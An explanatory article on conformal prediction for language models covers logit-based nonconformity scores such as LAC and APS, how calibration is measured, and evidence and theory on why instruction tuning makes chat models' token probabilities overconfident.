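# Logit-based nonconformity scores for instruction-tuned language models: miscalibration and alternatives

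## What does a nonconformity score do in conformal prediction?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers to a question instead of a single answer. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the method builds its sets so that at least 90% of them, on average, contain the right answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the mathematics in a 2005 book.

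Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits a question according to some predictive model. The method finds a cut-off for this score and keeps the candidates that do not exceed it, so the score must contain almost all the information the method can use about a particular question. With a language model, the easiest score to build uses the probabilities the model already computes.

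### From logits to answer probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax converts logits into probabilities that add up to one, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability. For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually apply the softmax to the option letters alone. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, read the logits for the letters A to F at the last token of the prompt and normalised those six. This gives a distribution over the answers but discards any probability the model had placed on other openings, such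 as "Sure" or "The".

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of text. Developers usually train it further to follow requests, using example dialogues and often reinforcement learning from human ratings, which produces an instruction-tuned model, or chat model. Chat models expect their input in a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave base models plain text containing a line announcing a multiple-choice question, the question, four options and the word "Answer:". In the chat version, the question and options are in the user's turn, and "Answer:" begins the assistant's turn. In both cases the next token should be a letter.

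### Split conformal prediction

The version that nearly everyone uses is split conformal prediction. It leaves the model as it is and needs only a batch of questions with known answers, kept apart from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe in a form that takes a few lines of code:

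1. Choose a score s(x, y) for question x and candidate answer y.
2. Compute the score of the right answer to each of n calibration questions.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile of these n scores as the conformal threshold q̂, where α is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate and keep each one whose score is at or below q̂.

With 500 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the threshold in step 3 is the 451st smallest score. Taking 90% of 500 would give the 450th, and the extra place corrects for the finite sample. If n is very small (below nine when α = 0.1), the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every candidate.

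The coverage guarantee reads

P(right answer in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and if no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). The inequality holds for any model and any score, including a useless one. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a score made of random noise passes the test: the sets then hold a random sample of the options, large enough to reach the target.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration questions and the new question stays the same however they are reordered. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so does a random split of a fixed benchmark. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the guarantee in several ways, all of which rely on ranks. If the new question's score for its right answer is ranked together with the n calibration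 scores, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely. The score is therefore among the k smallest of the n+1 scores with probability at least k/(n+1). Choosing k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ makes this probability at least 1 − α, whatever the score measures.

Exchangeability fails when the new questions come from a different population. It can also fail, less noticeably, when the model's settings change after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines changes to two settings, the model's numerical precision and its temperature (a divisor applied to the logits before the softmax). The questions stay the same, but the procedure that produces the scores changes, so the old threshold was calibrated for a different score.

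Coverage is an average over questions, so a method can reach its target while failing on some kinds of question. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%. It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for every input, but no useful method can do this in general without further assumptions.

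The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Each set of calibration questions produces a threshold with a fixed long-run coverage near the target. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 90% target, that coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. With 50 questions, its standard deviation is about four percentage points, so 86% coverage in one small experiment does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

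### LAC and APS

Two scores dominate the work on multiple-choice questions, and both use nothing but the option probabilities. The simpler one, LAC, takes its name from "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers":

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

LAC scores an option as one minus its probability, so an option with probability 0.9 gets a score of 0.1. Thresholding the score at q̂ therefore keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂, and this cutoff is the same for every question.

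The other is APS ("adaptive prediction sets"), introduced by Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. If three options had exactly correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the natural 90% set would contain the first two, because adding options from the most probable down brings the total to 0.9 at the second. APS turns that procedure into a score by adding up the probabilities from the most probable option down to and including the candidate. The three options get 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0.

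Versions of this score differ in how they treat the candidate's own probability. Ye and colleagues count it in full, as here; Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates leave it out; and Romano and colleagues count a random fraction of it, which breaks ties and brings coverage closer to the target. The choice can matter a good deal with four options, though it would hardly matter with a thousand image classes.

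In an invented example, nine calibration questions have four options each, and the target error rate is 20%. For both scores, the threshold is the eighth smallest calibration score, since ⌈(9 + 1) × 0.8⌉ = 8.

| Calibration question | Probability of the right option | Probability ranked above it | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
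| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The LAC threshold is 0.70, so LAC keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. The APS threshold is 0.95. We now apply both thresholds to three new questions.

On the first question, the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.86, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. LAC keeps one option. APS keeps two, because the running total at the second option is 0.94, which is still within its cutoff. On the next question, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and LAC keeps two options while APS keeps three. On the last question, the model is close to guessing, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. APS again keeps three options. LAC keeps none because no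 option reaches 0.30, so the user gets an empty set on the question where the model is least certain.

In the table, this version of APS oddly gives the same score to question 1, which the model got right with near certainty, and question 9, where it gave the right option a probability of only 0.10. If the score left out the candidate's own probability, question 1 would score 0 and question 9 would score 0.85.

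### Why LAC is the usual choice

LAC's small sets in the example are no accident. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, asked which rule gives the smallest sets on average among all rules with a coverage of at least 1 − α. They proved that the best rule keeps every answer whose true conditional probability p(y | x) reaches one fixed level, the same for all questions. (A technical condition excludes a lump of probability sitting exactly at that level.)

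Adding an answer to a question's prediction set increases the set's size by one and its coverage by p(y | x). To reach 90% coverage with the smallest total size, the optimal rule adds the most probable answers first, across all questions, and stops at 90%. It may therefore leave a set empty when every answer to that question is improbable. Sadinle and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested either filling an empty set with an ordinary classifier's single best guess or lowering the thresholds until no set is empty.

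The theorem concerns the true conditional probabilities, meaning how often each answer is right given everything in the question, but a language model only estimates them. The calibration step maintains coverage even when the estimates are wrong, but there is no such guarantee for the size of the sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that the average size approaches the optimum as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. Their result does not apply if the estimates stay wrong, which may happen after instruction tuning.

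Even with perfect probabilities, LAC tends to give too much coverage to easy questions and too little to hard ones, because it uses one threshold for all of them. Romano and colleagues ran a simulation with ten classes and gave each method the true probabilities. LAC's coverage fell well below 90% on the part of the data it covered worst, while APS maintained its coverage there with slightly larger sets. When the probabilities are true, APS is also optimal in the sense that it gives the smallest sets that reach a given coverage on every question, not just on average. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that APS tends to spread coverage more evenly than other scores even when the probabilities are not the true ones. The choice between LAC and APS therefore depends on whether a user cares more about small sets or about coverage on hard questions.

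### Open-ended text

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, but a model can still assign a probability to any given text by multiplying its token probabilities together. The usual score is the negative logarithm of that product, as in *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026):

s(x, y) = −Σ_k log p(y_k | x, y_1 … y_(k−1))

Here y_k is the k-th token of the answer. The sum grows with every token, so an answer can get a high nonconformity score just because it is long. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.45, while a ten-token answer at 0.9 per token scores 1.05. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised score, which reverses the order, with 0.22 for the short answer and 0.11 for the long one. When there is a list of candidate labels, one can also exponentiate each label's average log-probability, normalise over the list, and use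 LAC on the result, as *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* does.

A bigger problem than length is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out. "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability, so each may score low even when their total probability is high. One solution is to sample several answers and group those with the same meaning. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) extends APS to such groups, but if no sampled group matches the reference answer, no set built from the samples can cover it.

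### Calibration and discrimination

Sadinle's theorem requires true conditional probabilities, which nobody can observe for a single question. Researchers instead check calibration, a weaker property. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

The standard measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N predictions into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

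ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), depends only on the order of the confidences, not their scale. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC measures discrimination; 100% is a perfect ranking and 50% is chance.

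A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, reporting 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Confidence is 0.1 below accuracy in the 0.9 bin and 0.8 above it in the 0.8 bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Yet the AUROC is 100%, because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A model with the same accuracy that always reports 0.6 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

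So calibration alone does not satisfy the theorem's assumption. If a model gave each of four options a probability of 0.25 on every question, and the correct option were placed at random, its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. But every LAC score and the threshold would be 0.75, so every prediction set would contain all four options.

The binning used to compute ECE can hide errors that cancel within a bin. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates construct a case in which the true calibration error is one half while the two-bin version is arbitrarily close to zero. Papers also differ in which probabilities they bin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include the probabilities of all four options, whereas many others use only the top answer's probability, so ECEs from different papers may not be comparable.

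### An early application to multiple-choice questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) combined these steps in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, which they believed was the first such study of large language models. They tested LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. For each question, they applied the softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D, averaged the resulting probabilities over ten prompts, and used LAC with an error rate of 10%. They used half of each subject's questions for calibration and half for testing, over 100 random splits.

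Average coverage met the 90% target in every subject, but the sets had to be large because the model was weak. They averaged 2.4 options in marketing and 3.7 out of four in formal logic, where they ruled out almost nothing. Set size was still informative, since the model's top answer was right more often on questions with small sets.

They also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating the threshold on one subject and testing it on another. A threshold calibrated on high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. The loss was smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

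The ECE of the option probabilities ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing, so the probabilities LAC used were reasonably well calibrated on average, though some confidence levels were further off. But LLaMA-13B is a base model, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are considerably more overconfident.

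## How far do chat models' token probabilities miss their accuracy?

The most direct way to measure the effect of instruction tuning is to compare a chat model with its base model on the same questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU with six open-weight models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the base model with a plain-text prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with the question inside its chat template. People rarely use a chat model without its template, but including the second condition separates the effect of training from the effect of the template.

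| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat template | Error rate, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

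An ECE of 0.167 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 17 percentage points on average. Tuning worsened calibration for all six models, adding an average of 13.1 points of ECE, and the template worsened it again for all six, adding another 2.7. Accuracy still improved, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template.

The size of the damage varies a lot. Within each family, the larger model lost less to tuning than the smaller one. The template accounts for about half of the total increase in Llama 3.1 8B and for almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. (The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, so the template's share may include an effect of the wording.)

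If a model gave its chosen answer a probability of 1 on every question, its ECE would equal its error rate (last column), because its confidence would exceed its accuracy by that amount. The two Gemma chat models have ECEs at or very near their error rates, which means they almost always gave their chosen answer a probability close to 1. The Qwen3 models' ECEs are 80 to 90% of their error rates, and the Llama models' only about half.

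This reading depends on the ECE covering only the model's top answer. The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but the published numbers don't fit. For a model that is always certain of one letter, the four-option ECE equals half the error rate, because the three rejected options are only slightly wrong on average. That would be 0.21 for Gemma 3 4B, but the published value is 0.421. The table probably shows top-answer errors, which would make it easier to compare with other work.

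### Earlier measurements

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two calibration plots on a subset of MMLU. Before post-training (all training after the next-token stage), GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times higher but still lower than for any of the six chat models in the table.

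Chat models from the same developer can also differ widely in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. On factual questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), calibration generally got worse after RLHF.

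For closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of which did not offer token probabilities, Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. They also defined ECE with squared gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of absolute ones. Their ECE of 0.14 for ChatGPT on TriviaQA therefore cannot be compared with the numbers in the table above.

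### More models and harder questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They repeated OpenAI's analysis on open-weight base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Besides MMLU, they used school science questions, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They gave each model three worked examples, restricted its output to the option letters and took the letters' probabilities as its confidence.

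Instruction tuning increased ECE in most of the model families, with Mistral's models as the main exception. ECE was much higher on maths and graduate science than on factual questions, so results from MMLU alone may understate a chat model's miscalibration on harder material.

Müller and colleagues also found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for nearly every question, a pattern they call polarisation. The Gemma error rates suggest the same pattern. Overconfidence only requires the probabilities to be too high, whereas a polarised model gives almost the same high probability whether the question is easy or hard.

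ECE can be low even when a model's confidence does not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that is always certain and answers 95% of questions correctly has an ECE of only 0.05, lower than that of most base models in the table. Because an always-certain model's ECE falls as its accuracy rises, a low ECE for a strong model on an easy test is weak evidence that its probabilities are useful.

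Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were as polarised as the ordinary chat models. Qwen3's reasoning model and two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 had more spread-out probabilities and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues noticed that the better-calibrated models tend to compare several options in their reasoning, while the others choose one early. They suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

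Instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting users' requests by purpose. After tuning, calibration worsened for five models and improved for three. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.173 to 0.066, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.396 to 0.329.

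The table above also includes Llama 3.1 8B, and there tuning raised its ECE from 0.066 to 0.118. The contradiction may come partly from how confidence was measured, since the intent study had to approximate it from free text instead of reading the probability of a single letter. But the base model's error of 0.396 is strikingly high. Base models' reputation for good calibration rests mostly on exam questions in a familiar format, and that calibration may not carry over to other tasks. The evidence that tuning hurts calibration remains strong for multiple-choice questions scored by letter probabilities.

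### Which stage of training does the damage?

Instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, and continues with reinforcement learning or a related method that makes preferred responses more likely. Most comparisons, including OpenAI's and the one with six model pairs, measure calibration only before the first stage and after the last, so they can't show which stage causes the miscalibration.

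Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran the training stages themselves, starting from the base model LLaMA-7B. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared the Alpaca and OpenAssistant datasets, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions and responses from 175 seed tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's conversations. After each of three passes through the data, they measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU.

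Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and further passes over the data made it even worse. Training on Alpaca did the most harm. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but its calibration then worsened. The researchers suspect that Alpaca's responses are too similar, and they found more varied meanings in OpenAssistant. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they compared only two datasets, which also differ in style and in who wrote them.

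Three passes of reinforcement learning on the Alpaca model with PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, produced no significant further loss of calibration. This is the main evidence that the miscalibration comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The model had already been through the most harmful version of supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to damage. The researchers also used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. LoRA protected calibration in their supervised experiments, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 as training went on. Reinforcement learning on all the parameters could have a different effect.

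*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three Mistral 7B models and, in contrast to the result for LLaMA-7B, found significant miscalibration only after preference training. The study measured calibration over the meanings of answers, so its finding doesn't directly contradict the LLaMA-7B result, but it does make preference training hard to rule out as a cause.

The question may not have a single answer for reasoning models. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, further trained one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on maths problems in three separate ways. One version learned to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy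 distillation.

One study computed a confidence score from the model's most probable next tokens, before the model began reasoning, and tested whether the score predicted which problems it would solve. The original chat model had an average AUROC of 59%. Distillation raised this to 64%, imitation lowered it to 53%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 32%. An AUROC below 50% means the ranking is backwards, so the version trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it would fail.

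The order changed after the reasoning was complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote among the most confident 10%. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it by about five points for the other two. These results concern ranking, not calibration, and training started from a chat model. Still, they show that one training method can make confidence worse at one point in a response and more useful at another.

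### Miscalibrated is not the same as uninformative

A badly calibrated model can still rank its right answers above its wrong ones, so its probabilities may still be informative. Uninformative probabilities would be a worse fault for conformal prediction. Labelled questions can show how often answers scored 0.95 are correct, but they cannot make the scores separate right answers from wrong ones if every answer scores 0.95.

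*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested calibration and discrimination in 14 chat models. Twelve were open-weight models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from five datasets: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge, which covers science, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. With two phrasings of the prompt, the models gave almost 600,000 responses in total.

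The models had to reply with a letter and no explanation. Each model wrote its reply by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the researchers then found the letter in the text and recorded its probability. In the 0.3% of cases where they could not find an answer, they counted the response as wrong with a confidence of zero.

The models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with only fourteen models, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so a moderate improvement in calibration with accuracy could easily have gone undetected. In each of the three model families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, the larger chat model was better calibrated than the smaller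 one. This is consistent with such an improvement, but the larger models also made fewer mistakes, which left less room for overconfidence.

Discrimination behaved differently. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, and even the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.5. These are some of the models, with averages over all datasets and phrasings:

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
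| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Falcon 7B's accuracy was barely above chance, and so was its AUROC, which measures how well a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC. But AUROC doesn't depend only on accuracy, since SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate and their AUROCs were almost 16 points apart. It also depends on the dataset. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun or blank refers to, the average AUROC over all models was only 57.9%.

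Plaut and colleagues also tried the raw logit of the chosen letter as a confidence score for the 12 models where they could obtain it. The logit also predicted correctness, but for most models less well than the probability did. This may be because a single logit does not show how strong the competing options were.

Miscalibrated probabilities can still be useful, as one experiment showed by letting models decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining scored zero. Each model declined whenever its probability fell below a confidence cut-off, which was chosen for that model from just 20 labelled questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 1.7 points per 100 questions to 27.0, and Llama 3 70B from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4 Turbo, which had fewer mistakes to avoid, went from 60.0 to 65.2. The probabilities didn't have to be corrected first, because the cut-off only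 needed to be in the right place on each model's distorted scale. Split conformal prediction chooses its threshold from labelled questions in much the same way.

Müller and colleagues argue that a polarised model has lost the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that no later correction can restore it. This would be true if the probabilities were identical. But a model can give 0.9999 to one answer and 0.98 to another, and these can still be ranked although both look like certainty on a calibration plot. The study reports AUROC values but does not use them as a criterion, so it shows more clearly that the probabilities bunch together than that their order is lost.

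Exact ties are a more serious problem. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. No confidence threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones when they are tied. How much this matters depends on how many of the tied answers are wrong.

Another limitation of AUROC is that it only compares the probabilities of the model's chosen answers across questions. A prediction set also depends on the small probabilities of the other options, because when the chosen answer is wrong, the set can cover the right one only by including an option the model rejected. A model could have a high AUROC and still rank its second, third and fourth choices almost at random.

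### Which models can be tested?

Measuring what tuning did to a model's token probabilities requires access to those probabilities and to the base version. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and several Mistral models offer both, which is why nearly all the before-and-after evidence comes from them. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss but no base version, so researchers can see that its probabilities are polarised but not how they looked before tuning. Even with both versions available, Müller and colleagues had to drop the base version of Gemma 3 27B from this part of their study, because none of the option letters appeared among its 20 most probable tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a different prompt and got usable probabilities from a Gemma 3 27B base model.

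There is much less evidence for closed models. GPT-4 Turbo's token probabilities were available through OpenAI's interface, so outsiders could measure its discrimination, but only OpenAI could compare GPT-4 with its base model. The newest closed model in these studies is GPT-5.2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked it to judge given answers and did not measure the probabilities of its answer letters. It was more confident when an answer appeared to be its own.

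Developers rarely report how well their models are calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examines the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. The paper presents this as an illustration rather than a full survey, and names the GPT-4 report as the notable earlier exception.

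The newest models in the comparison by Müller and colleagues were released in July and August 2025, so the direct measurements lag behind the models people use. Applying those ECE values to a model from late 2026 would be a guess, especially since reasoning models from different developers already differed so much. Anyone who can get token probabilities from a newer model can measure its ECE and AUROC on the labelled questions that conformal calibration already requires.

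## Why does instruction tuning distort token probabilities?

In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruction tuning worsened calibration about five times as much as the chat template did. The likeliest explanation is that the stages of training optimise different things. Pretraining minimises a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Preference training and reinforcement learning maximise a reward, which doesn't tie an answer's probability to how often it is right. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss but applies it to much less text, and that text is less typical.

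### Log loss

During pretraining, each token costs the model −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a question with two possible answers, of a kind where the first answer is right a fraction q of the time. If the model gives the first answer probability p, its expected loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true frequency. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 at p = 0.7 and 0.693 at p = 0.5. Overconfidence raises it further, to 0.935 at p = 0.95 and 1.389 at p = 0.99.

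Other measures of success lack this property. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability, so every p above 0.5 gives the same accuracy. If the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, the expected share of right answers is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). With q = 0.7 this equals 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for each right answer maximises this quantity, so it pushes p towards 1 even when the best available answer is wrong 30% of the time.

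### Why a real base model comes close

No model reaches the lowest possible loss, so the algebra alone doesn't show that real base models are calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model can be far from optimal and still be calibrated. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 70% on some group of questions but gets 60% of them right. Lowering every 70% to 60% would reduce its loss, from 0.696 to 0.673 if each question has two possible answers. The model can make this correction without learning any new facts, so it should already have done so during pretraining.

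The theory covers answers of any length, and a multiple-choice letter is the simplest case. The researchers sample many responses to a question, group them by meaning and take the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no remapping of its confidences would lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when remapping could lower its loss only slightly.

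The next step is to assume that pretraining already makes every improvement the model could easily learn. Earlier work partly supports this assumption. If small networks can express a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves almost nothing for those corrections to improve.

The argument also requires the correction to be easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has generated any of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could do this, provided the model can predict at every point how likely it is to end up at its most probable answer. The proof shows that a slightly larger model could represent the correction, but not that training would find it.

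This condition concerns which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. It holds automatically when the answer is a multiple-choice letter, because the next-token probabilities are the distribution over answers. It tends to fail for long calculations, where the model cannot predict its result before working through them. To test this, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a grade-school maths question alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. Calibration error was low where the adapters succeeded, and they failed mainly when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

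The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. TruthfulQA breaks this assumption because the most common written answers to its questions may be false.

### What preference training optimises

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model r to people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned version. For a given prompt, the objective is to maximise

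E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the distribution of the model's responses and π_ref that of the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the model's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take from earlier work:

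π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. For two answers a and b, the odds become

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward of the first is higher by 0.5, and β is 0.1. The new odds are 1.5 × e⁵, or about 223 to 1, and the first answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.996. With β = 0.5 it would be 0.80, and with β = 1 it would be 0.71.

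Under the standard reward model, the share of people who prefer a to b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), so a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% prefer a. Instruction tuning has turned this mild preference among the labellers into near certainty in the model.

That certainty is justified only if the reward almost always favours the right answer. Across many questions like this one, the reward gap may sometimes favour the first answer and sometimes the second, but after training the model gives the favoured answer a probability of at least 0.99 every time. If the reward favoured the right answer on every question, accuracy would be 100%, in line with the model's confidence. If it did so on 80% of them, confidence would exceed accuracy by about 19 points, and no term in the objective would correct the difference.

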